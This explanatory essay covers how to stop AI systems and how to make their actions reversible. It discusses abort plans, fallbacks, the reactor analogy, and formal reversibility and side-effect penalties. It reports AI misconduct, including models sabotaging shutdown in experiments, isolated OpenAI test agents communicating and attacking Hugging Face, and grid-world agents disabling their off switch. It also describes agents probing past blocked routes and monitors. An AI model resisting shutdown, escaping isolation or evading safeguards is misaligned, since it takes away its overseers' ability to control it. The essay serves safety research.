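Stopping an AI does not necessarily stop the processes it has started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint a car pink. The AI builds tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. When its operators press the off switch, the AI obeys and takes no further action, but the machines keep copying themselves and painting.

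Yudkowsky calls a plan "abortable" if people can switch it, at any time, to one with very little effect on the world. For example, an AI using self-replicating machines to paint a car pink would design them from the start so that a single instruction made all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. The AI would then have to do almost nothing after receiving the order. Aborting the plan would not undo the work already done, so the car might be left half pink.

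The timing of an abort matters because the leftover activity can grow. Suppose the machines double in number every hour, and the operators switch off the AI when there are 1,000 of them. If the machines keep doubling, there are about a million ten hours later. The aftermath A in the loss formula then depends on how long the processes run after the halt, so it can't be treated as a fixed amount.

The order must also reach every machine. If the machines double every hour and the order destroys 99.9 percent of a million, the remaining 1,000 become about a million again in ten hours. An almost complete abort is very useful when the remaining machines are harmless and stay put, but it only delays the problem when they multiply.

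A present-day agent that organizes a sale might rent servers, start two helper agents, schedule 50,000 emails and order leaflets from a printer, all of which would remain after the agent stopped. To abort the sale, someone needs a list of these items and has to cancel each one. The order also matters, because revoking all the agent's passwords first may remove the access that the cancellation program needs to call off the emails. That program should therefore have its own passwords. Bengio and colleagues name several of these tasks, including ending helper agents and background jobs, but leave the safe retirement of agents to future work.

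Operators may want to abort because they no longer trust the AI, which is a problem if the AI designed the self-destruct instruction. One alternative is to make every process expire unless someone renews it. A rented server might shut down after 15 minutes without a fresh approval, and a helper agent's password might stop working after an hour. Then nobody has to find each process and tell it to stop.

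Expiring approvals work only if stopping is safe. After Fukushima's reactors shut down, they still produced decay heat and needed cooling, so a cooling pump that switched itself off when its approval expired would be dangerous. An agent that controls such equipment has to hand control to someone before stopping.

### Who takes over when the system is off

The same problem arises on a larger scale when many people rely on an AI system. In one failure that Perez considers, a misaligned agent that manages a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. They take several days to come back, and people have no other supply in the meantime. The agent is hypothetical, but in early September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination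 capacity.

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1.

The withdrawal showed that a company can switch off a widely available model quickly, but it was a poor test of what happens to people who depend on one. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before. A hospital or tax office that had built its procedures around one model for two years would have been much worse off, especially with 90 minutes' notice.

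An organization that depends on an AI system needs a fallback that it has tried out. For urgent work, this may mean having enough staff on duty who still know how to do the job by hand, and records they can open without the AI. The organization could test the fallback by working without the system for a few hours every month. The fallback can be slower and less capable, as long as it keeps the essential work going.

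Switching to another AI provider is easier, but it can fail when many customers do it at once. If one provider handles 60 percent of all requests and its only rival handles the other 40 percent, a rival that can increase its load by a fifth can take on only 8 of the 60 percentage points. The two services may also depend on the same cloud company or underlying model, in which case stopping that shared component could disable both, a common-cause failure.

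A fallback makes it easier to stop an AI system. Someone who knows that pressing the button will close every pharmacy in the country will want to be very sure first, and will take longer to decide. Electricity companies have long kept reserve capacity for the sudden loss of a large power station, so reactor operators do not have to weigh an emergency shutdown against a blackout. Perez argues that AI law likewise needs two layers, one to make stops possible and one to limit the damage when a stop fails or comes too late. He also warns that rules must guard against stopping too much as well as too little.

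### Where the reactor comparison holds and where it fails

Several lessons from reactors apply well to AI systems. Designers can make the stop independent of the system it controls, ensure that it works when its own power or software fails, and plan for activity that continues afterward. They can also let the system speed up only slowly but stop as fast as possible. The comparison is weaker for predicting the system, reaching all of it, and dealing with attempts to avoid the stop.

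Reactor engineers can calculate how fast power will rise for a given multiplication factor, and how much a set of rods will lower that factor. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a new AI model will behave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company's work toward structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe. It also discusses how hard it is to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

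Understanding an AI model matters less for stopping it than for deciding when to stop it. Control Room refuses requests in the same way whether or not anyone understands the model that made them, and so does a limit on payments. But operators need some understanding to recognize a dangerous situation in time and to know which effects a limit has missed. Understanding the physics did not guarantee this at Chernobyl, where engineers had known about the control rods' effect for more than two years without fixing it.

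A reactor's fuel is in one building, and dropping the control rods affects all of it. Similarly, a company that runs its model only on its own computers can refuse every request at once, however many copies are running, as Anthropic's withdrawal showed. But if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, anyone may be running a copy, and no single operator can stop them all. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible.

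Even a company's own agents can act on systems it does not control. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and it did not trace the intrusion to them until four days later.

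At the Salem nuclear plant, opening either of two breakers would have dropped all the control rods, so the second breaker made a failure less likely. But when an AI agent is running as 1,000 separate copies, a stop order has to work on every one, so each additional copy makes a failure more likely. If the order independently has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each copy, the chance that all of them stop is about 37 percent.

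Unlike the neutrons in a reactor, an AI agent may look for a way around the mechanism meant to stop it. Perez considers this the main difference between AI agents and everything the law has had to stop before. An agent does not need to fear death to resist, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the agent off. In Schlatter's experiments, some models sabotaged the shutdown to complete ordinary assignments.

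The usual calculations for backups become unreliable when an AI system is searching for a way past them. Suppose operators have blocked 20 routes to a forbidden result, and each block independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty. An accident that involves one route gets through 1 percent of the time. A system that tries all 20 finds at least one open about 18 percent of the time. The chance is higher if it can also learn from each attempt or disable the monitor that watches all the routes. Varying the safeguards helps against shared faults, but a capable system might study each of them in turn.

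It is uncertain how much weight this deserves today. Perez notes that the experiments are artificial and that models often suspect they are being tested. In more realistic scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misconduct, at about 16 percent. Perez found only two examples of resistance among the 1,213 real incidents, and both are weak. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. But only a tenth of the incidents involved agents, and the median incident dates from 2024, so they provide little evidence about the most capable agents of late 2026.

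Bengio and colleagues also leave this problem largely aside. Their companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, and it excludes agents that work exactly as built while pursuing the wrong goals. Meeting the interruptibility principle would still help against such an agent, but a design that is adequate for accidents may not be adequate against an opponent.

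### What kept the first reactor safe

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, uses Chicago Pile-1 to make a more pessimistic argument. The safeguards a visitor would have noticed in 1942, the axe and the buckets of cadmium, offered real protection only because Fermi understood delayed neutrons and kept the power rising slowly.

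On this view, AI companies have safety measures such as monitors, access controls and a 35-second stop, but they do not know at what point a system would become able to act faster than those measures or get around them. How careful a company looks may therefore not show whether it is about to cross that point.

Fermi's team used measurements as well as theory, building its reactor pile in layers and counting neutrons as it grew. Uranium spontaneously gives off a few stray neutrons, and in a pile that is not yet critical, each one starts a chain that eventually dies out. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, the average chain contains about 1 / (1 − k) neutrons: 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The count therefore climbs steeply as the pile approaches the critical point, and the team could work out in advance roughly which layer would bring it there.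 Someone who knew much less theory than Fermi could have told from those readings that something important was about to happen. AI developers could similarly raise capabilities in small steps, measure after each one and keep the safeguards in case the measurements are wrong.

This reply is a good argument for small steps, but it depends on having something to measure. The neutron count rose predictably before the pile became dangerous, and counting could not change how the pile behaved. No known test of an AI system gives an equally dependable warning. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model in July only after staff had begun to use it. Those failures were mild enough for the company to pause access and learn from them. Small steps remain reasonable as long as people can notice and survive each new failure.

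## Formal definitions of a reversible action

Small steps are much safer when people can undo them. To check in advance whether an action can be undone, a program needs a definition of "reversible" that it can apply. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, mostly treat reversibility as a yes-or-no property. Machine learning researchers have tended to measure it on a scale, so that a robot can weigh a small loss of options against the value of finishing its task.

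### States, actions and policies

Both fields start from a model of the world. A state is a description of everything the model tracks, and an action changes one state into another. An action may have a precondition (a robot can put down a vase only if it is holding one), and it may have several outcomes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. It receives a reward, which may be negative, at each step, and is trained to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

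Suppose a vase can be on a table, on the floor or broken. In one step, a robot can move the vase from the table to the floor or back, break it wherever it is, or do nothing. It can't mend a broken vase. The model includes only these three states, so a vase that comes back to the table with a chip counts as fully restored.

### From an exact inverse to a probable return

The strictest definition requires a single action that cancels the original one. If action a turns state s into a(s), then b is the inverse of a when b(a(s)) = s. For example, moving a vase from a table to the floor can be undone by lifting it back, but breaking the vase has no inverse.

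Defining an action as reversible only if a single other action can undo it rules out many actions that most people would call reversible. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road. The truck can't drive straight back, but it may be able to return through C. Planning researchers therefore usually call an action reversible if some sequence of actions, of any length, leads back to the original state.

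*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of reversibility for actions with uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after each possible outcome, there is at least a chance of returning to the state before the action. It is strongly reversible if some policy is sure to return there eventually, assuming that any outcome that can happen will happen if the agent tries often enough.

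An action that can eventually be reversed can still be expensive to reverse. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a cost to each action and ask whether an agent can get back within a budget. In their example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to its cart at a cost of 1. Undoing an order after the item has shipped costs 12: 10 to return the item, 1 to find it again and 1 to put it back in the cart. But the item may become unavailable just before the agent adds it, and then the agent has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so although placing the order is strongly reversible, the cost of reversing it has no upper limit.

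If adding the item failed one time in ten, the average cost of reversal would be only about 12.2. But the model contains no probabilities, so it can't distinguish a rare nuisance from a likely disaster. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when reversal is guaranteed and low-cost, and ask a person otherwise.

A looser definition accepts a return that is merely probable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that explores until someone recalls it at time T. They call its policy δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

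P(the agent gets home from its state at time T) ≥ δ

For a robot helicopter that is learning to fly, a δ of 0.99 means a 99 percent chance of landing safely when the experiment ends.

The agent must be able to choose the return policy using only what it knows. Suppose a skier knows that one of two trails out of a valley is safe and the other ends at a cliff, but not which is which. A way back exists, but the skier has only a 50 percent chance of picking it. Moldovan and Abbeel give an abstract version of this case to show why the existence of a way back is not enough.

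Some learning programs make the definition stricter still by requiring the agent to return to the same state within K steps. With K set to 2, the truck's return through C just qualifies.

### One state or every state

An action may be reversible in one state but not in another. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general definition that covers the earlier ones. It defines what it means for an action to be reversible throughout a chosen set of states, which may contain a single state or every state in which the action is possible. An action that is reversible in every state in which it is possible is universally reversible. If the same sequence of actions undoes the action throughout the chosen set, the action is uniformly reversible, and that sequence is its reverse plan.

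Universal reversibility does not guarantee a single reverse plan that works from every starting state. Suppose a program sets a thermostat to 18 degrees, whatever the setting was before. Anyone who knows the old setting can restore it, so the action is universally reversible. But the action erases the old setting from the thermostat. The thermostat ends up in the same state whether it started at 21 or 23, so no single sequence of actions can restore both.

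A program can detect this problem without searching for a way to undo the action. The thermostat command changes the temperature setting, a variable that its precondition does not mention. Canonaco and colleagues use an earlier result by Med's group to reject any such action. A command to "change the setting from 21 to 18" would pass the test because it is possible only when the current setting is 21.

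Chrpa and colleagues proved a related result for actions that pass the test. Provided each variable in the model has at least two possible values, if such an action has a reverse plan that works in every state, it also has one that uses only the variables in its precondition. The program can therefore ignore all other variables. For example, to find out whether a truck can always return from B to A, it has to check only the road map, not where the packages are.

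Extra conditions can make driving from A to B reversible only in some states. For example, if a truck may enter a place only when no other truck is there, it can return through C only when C is free. If the map has no route from B to A, the drive is irreversible in every state.

### How hard it is to decide

A program could in principle answer any of these questions by listing every state and following every action. But a model with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, and each additional fact doubles that number.

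Morak and colleagues showed that when each action's outcome is certain, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, as is planning. A program can decide reversibility with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially longer as the description of the problem grows.

The proof turns an arbitrary planning problem into a question about reversibility. It adds one action that sets up the problem from an empty state and another that returns to the empty state once the problem is solved. The setup action is reversible exactly when the problem has a solution. Because the setup action applies only in the empty state, deciding reversibility in a single state can already be as hard as solving the planning problem. Checking every state takes more work, but it doesn't put deciding ordinary reversibility in a harder complexity class.

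Med and colleagues extended the analysis to uncertain outcomes. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a workshop paper from July 2026, then considered general rules such as "load a package into a truck", which cover any number of packages and trucks:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the agent get back, if outcomes are certain? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does it have a chance of getting back after every outcome? | PSPACE-complete |
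| Is it sure to get back eventually? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it sure to get back with one policy for all starting states? | at least as hard as EXPTIME, at most NEXPTIME |
| Is a general rule reversible, for a fixed list of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is a general rule reversible, for any objects and any logical condition? | undecidable |

Any method for solving an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. As far as anyone knows, a guaranteed return is therefore harder to check than a return when outcomes are certain. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs.

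Real problems are often easier than the worst case. Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks, looking for a single way to undo each one that would work from every state. Of these, 900 had at least a possible return. For 383 of the 900, the return was guaranteed at a limited cost and usually took only one action. Another 506 had a guaranteed return but no cost limit in the restricted search, although 504 of those came from one benchmark. The method showed that 158 actions were irreversible. It left the other 813, about 43 percent, undecided, so an agent that asked for approval whenever the test was inconclusive would ask very often.

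### Relative reachability

A yes-or-no answer is of little help to a robot that has to choose between two ways of crossing a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how easily a robot can get from state x to state y. Their formula is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and E is the average over chance. If the robot can't reach y, R is 0. If γ is 1, distance stops mattering and R is simply the best available chance of ever reaching y. With γ set to 0.9, the vase example gives these values:

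| Starting from | To the table | To the floor | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On the floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest penalty is 1 − R, where R measures how easily the robot can get from its current state to a baseline state. If a vase is on the table in the baseline state, moving it to the floor has a penalty of 0.1 and breaking it has a penalty of 1.

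This penalty can't exceed 1, so in a room with 100 vases it is as large for breaking one as for breaking all of them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how easily the robot can reach every state, not just the baseline. If x is the current state, b is the baseline and |S| is the number of states, the relative reachability penalty is

d(x; b) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all states s. The robot then receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

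With the vase on the floor, the state where it is on the table is slightly harder to reach than in the baseline (0.9 instead of 1), while the other two states are no harder to reach. The penalty is 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03. Breaking the vase puts both intact states out of reach, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63.

Since the penalty is only one part of the reward, the agent can still take an irreversible action when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would stop it from breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the robot breaks the eggs because it can't finish the task otherwise, but it walks around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

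The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. Suppose every vase in a room is either intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second brings the total to 0.75, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot that has already broken nine vases would have almost no reason to avoid breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

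The formula is also impractical for large problems because it compares every pair of states. A model with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion billion pairs. The proposed alternative uses a smaller set of representative states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how well the robot could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal the robot might have had. For goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the robot could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses

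PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the actual task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the designer wrote the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the vase is on the table, γ is again 0.9, and there are three auxiliary goals. Each pays 1 for every step that begins with the vase in a particular state:

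| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move to the floor | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Vase on the floor | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |

Moving the vase changes the attainable rewards by 1.8 in total, and breaking it changes them by 18. Dividing by SCALE, which is 26.2, gives about 0.07 and 0.69. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner's experiments, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.41 higher than the penalty for moving it. The robot would choose to break the vase only if that earned at least 0.41 more reward from the task.

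Some of the penalty for moving the vase comes from a gain, since a vase on the floor makes the second goal easier. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But a penalty on all change also discourages useful change.

The method can still fail to protect the off switch when the effect of disabling it is delayed. Suppose a robot will be shut off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable reward of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch keeps the robot on indefinitely and continuing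 to do nothing lets it be shut off. One remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several more steps before comparing the two.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in 2019 in five small grid worlds, where a robot could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its off switch. The robot learned over 6,000 episodes, gaining 1 point for completing the task and losing 2 for causing the side effect. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to make the robot cautious. But the basic version, which compared only one step, still disabled the off switch.

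The weight λ must also be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the robot could earn nothing from any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled SCALE and the net reward was 1 − λ, so the robot never finished if λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a newer approach that adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the Q-values with other kinds of scores, which matters for systems where nobody can calculate Q-values.

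### The vase on the conveyor belt

In the examples so far, the vase stays on the table if the robot does nothing. Now suppose the vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break unless the robot removes it, which earns the robot a reward. Whether a penalty encourages the robot to leave the vase safely on the floor depends on the baseline, which is the state the robot compares its own state with.

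One choice of baseline is the **starting state**. The vase was intact at the start, so the robot has a reason to keep it that way. But this baseline also treats changes that the robot did not cause as damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

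The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in if the robot had never done anything. In the restaurant example, the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. In the vase example, the vase would have broken, so saving it makes the world differ from the baseline, and the robot may keep incurring a penalty for that difference. The robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

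In the three-state model, the vase is already broken in the baseline, so the broken state has a reachability of 1. From a state with an intact vase, the broken state is one step away, so its reachability is 0.9. The relative reachability penalty is therefore 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03, at every step while the vase is intact. Setting γ to 1 removes this difference and the incentive to break the vase.

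**Stepwise inaction** compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing on its latest step only. The robot receives one penalty for removing the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the robot has no further penalty to avoid, and putting the vase back would bring a new one.

That last claim holds only if the robot looks ahead, because a vase that has just returned to the belt is still intact. The robot therefore has to compare both imagined futures, assuming it does nothing further in either. The vase breaks in one and survives in the other.

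Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in 2018 by training simple learning programs for 10,000 episodes and repeating each experiment 20 times. A score of 1 meant the best behavior and 0 the unwanted behavior. They also used a third grid world, in which a robot had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. With the discounted version of relative reachability, the results were:

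| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | leaves the vase safe | avoids the corner |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi | puts the vase back | avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi | leaves the vase safe | avoids the corner |

A robot with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, but 0 with the box. In the first two cases, a badly chosen penalty caused the behavior it should have prevented. The simple 1 − R penalty failed with the box under every baseline, because it penalized a slightly inconvenient position as much as a permanent trap.

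Stepwise inaction still depends on what "doing nothing" means. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, and the crash spills any coffee in the car. This baseline would therefore not penalize a robot driver for spilling the coffee. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to specify it separately for each task. Designers of emergency stops have the same problem when a machine has no safe state to stop in.

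### Early experiments with learned reversibility

The penalties above assume that the program knows, or can simulate, what its actions do. A robot in a new place has to learn this, and it may do irreversible damage while learning.

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method was an early attempt to prevent that. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculated a lower bound on the chance of getting home, which is faster but rules out some safe policies. Their program explored grids of up to 50 by 100 squares and a simulated stretch of Martian terrain better than standard methods, which can get stuck.

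*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies together, one to perform a task and the other to put everything back so that the robot could try again. Before each action, the reset policy estimated how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate was below a threshold, the reset policy took over and returned to the start. In a grid world, where the estimate was the probability of a successful reset, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without lengthening training.

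Eysenbach and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots. A robot that pushed a puck learned as well as one trained in the usual way, though more slowly, and needed half as many manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up performing better, because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff. But the estimates come from the same training they are supposed to make safe, so they are least reliable at the beginning. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators at once and used their disagreement to judge how cautious to be.

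In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed estimating reversibility from the order of events. If an action changes state s into state s′, the program looks through recorded episodes for pairs of times at which the two states occurred and calculates

ψ = (pairs in which s′ comes after s) / (all pairs)

In recordings of the vase, the intact state always comes before the broken one, so ψ, the probability that the first state precedes the second, is 1. If the robot keeps moving the vase between the table and the floor, each state comes first about half the time, so ψ is close to 0.5. The program can estimate ψ without anyone labeling the actions, and it can then avoid any action whose ψ is above a threshold.

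ψ can also be 1 for a reversible action, such as moving the vase to the floor, if the robot has never moved the vase back. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) points out that the estimate depends on how the agent behaved and considers only events close together in time, so it can miss a way back that takes many steps.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) compared Grinsztajn's method with a program that learned to recognize irreversible states directly. When the program classified its current state as irreversible, it could request help from a person. This is useful for a stuck robot, but the warning comes after the irreversible step.

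### The 2025 rollback study

Sorstkins and colleagues combined an estimate of reversibility with an undo operation. Their program records how often the agent returns to a state within K steps of taking a given action there. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for actions with a low return rate. If the result of an action looks much worse than expected, the program rolls the agent back to the state it was in before the action.

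They tested it on two standard problems. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares beside a cliff. Each step costs 1, and a fall costs 100 and returns the agent to the start. In the other, a taxi has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination. Each ordinary step again costs 1, and trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place costs 10. Sorstkins and colleagues ran 100,000 episodes for each version of the program and also tested the parts separately:

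| Version | Falls per episode | Cliff reward | Illegal taxi actions per episode | Taxi reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full system | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

The full system cut falls by 99.8 percent, but the entire reduction came from rollback. With the reversibility penalty alone, the agent performed slightly worse than with ordinary learning, and adding the penalty to rollback lowered the reward.

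The program undid an action by setting the agent's next state equal to its previous one, which is easy in a simulation, so the agent did not have to learn how to undo anything. The published averages are also consistent only if a rolled-back step carried no penalty. In the taxi problem, the full system took about 699 steps per episode and rolled back 111.5 of them. The other 587 steps account for the entire reward of −567.1.

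The number of rollbacks is very close to the ordinary agent's 110.2 illegal actions. This suggests that the agent kept attempting illegal actions about as often as before, and that the program erased each one along with its penalty. If every rolled-back step had carried the usual penalty of 10, the reward would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than with ordinary learning.

The cliff results have the same pattern. With rollback alone, the agent had 2.4 rollbacks per episode, compared with 2.2 falls for the ordinary agent. Subtracting 100 for each rollback would lower its reward to about −415. The shortest safe path takes 13 steps, but the ordinary agent and the full system both averaged more than 180, so neither had learned the route well.

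Nearly all of the reported benefit therefore depends on the experimenters' undo, which is instant and perfect, carries no penalty, and works even after the worst mistakes. A robot at a real cliff has no comparable undo, but a software agent may have something closer if its operators keep backups or delay deletions. For such an agent, the study is modest evidence that a working undo is more useful than an estimate of which actions are reversible.

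## Why an action cannot be called reversible on its own

The definitions in the previous section all start from a list of states that someone has chosen. The three-state vase model leaves out chips, so the owner of a chipped heirloom could reasonably disagree with an answer about reversibility that is correct within the model. Even when people agree about chips, the same action may be reversible one day and irreversible the next, or reversible for one person and not for another.

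### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Stuart Armstrong (2019) described a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and its balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way.

Whether the robot can reverse this depends on what people want from the water. If they care only about the rough quantity, it can dip the bucket back into the pool. If they care about the balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about the exact molecules, nobody can restore them. In Armstrong's example, the same bucket might hold ordinary water, water carefully salt-balanced for an industrial purpose, or water from the last bath that the owner's adored husband took before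 he died.

He argues that almost every action is, strictly speaking, irreversible, because it closes off some possibilities forever. People call an action reversible when they can get back to a state so similar to the original that they don't care about the difference. Any measure of reversibility therefore needs some information about what people care about.

Armstrong added a note to the post to rule out having the robot walk around every bucket. For any action, someone could imagine a goal that it would permanently ruin, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be willing to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the water and there is a good reason to do so, and both conditions depend on human judgment.

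Alex Turner replied under Armstrong's post that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, is based on the robot's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, not on how much the world has changed. It is mainly meant to keep the robot from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. Armstrong objected that the robot's behavior would depend on which goals the designer draws at random. The robot could protect water that nobody wants if the goals involve salts or molecules, and could sacrifice water that somebody treasures if they don't. Turner replied that a reasonably farsighted robot would still walk around the bucket, since kicking it would disturb most of the auxiliary goals, and that there was no real risk in leaving it alone. Armstrong agreed about the risk in this case, but said that a robot must sometimes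 kick the equivalent of a bucket, as he explained in a note added to the post.

Turner later explained why random goals might still work, in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). A robot's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. A robot that dies can no longer pursue any goal, while one that becomes faster can probably pursue most goals better. A robot that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, "perhaps accidentally." In follow-up experiments in larger simulated environments, a single arbitrary goal was enough for good results. But Turner said such methods have a lot of trouble when a robot must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on what people really want. A robot running toward a bucket whose history is unknown faces such a choice.

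Other commenters on Armstrong's post tried to distinguish the buckets without asking about anyone's preferences. Michael Cohen suggested using the cost of replacement. A salt mixture that is useful and expensive to recreate matters to many possible goals, so losing it would bring a larger penalty than losing ordinary water. Donald Hobson suggested looking further ahead. If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are wrong, refilling the bucket from the pool does not reverse the action, because a huge difference follows later. Both proposals could plausibly separate the industrial water from the ordinary water, but neither protects the bathwater, which is easy to imitate, useless to almost everyone, and important only because of whose bath it was.

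Victoria Krakovna, who had proposed relative reachability with colleagues, thought the talk of molecules was a distraction. She wrote that the core of the objection is that a measure with no information about human values can't distinguish a treasured bucket from a worthless one. In her view, Turner and Armstrong should agree if Turner uses human preferences to choose the auxiliary goals, but otherwise his method may penalize kicking either bucket equally. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent but said a deeper disagreement remained about what such methods need to achieve.

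Krakovna then described two ways a designer can include preferences. One is the weight of the whole penalty, which can be low if the robot is on its way to put out a fire. The other is a separate weight for each state or goal. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for walking around the bucket, and for kicking it loses 0.1 points if it holds ordinary water, 5 if it holds industrial water and 100 if it holds the bathwater. The robot kicks only the ordinary bucket. If a fire raises the loss for walking around to 50 points, the robot also kicks the industrial bucket, but not the bathwater. The robot can't work out these numbers by examining the water.

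Krakovna and Armstrong ended in full agreement on this point. Krakovna accepted measures that use human preferences, as long as they need less information about those preferences than a machine would need to learn human values in general. A robot might infer some of that information from how people have arranged its workplace. Armstrong said such methods need "some but not all" of human preferences. They need some to handle cases like the bucket, but they don't need all of them because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect.

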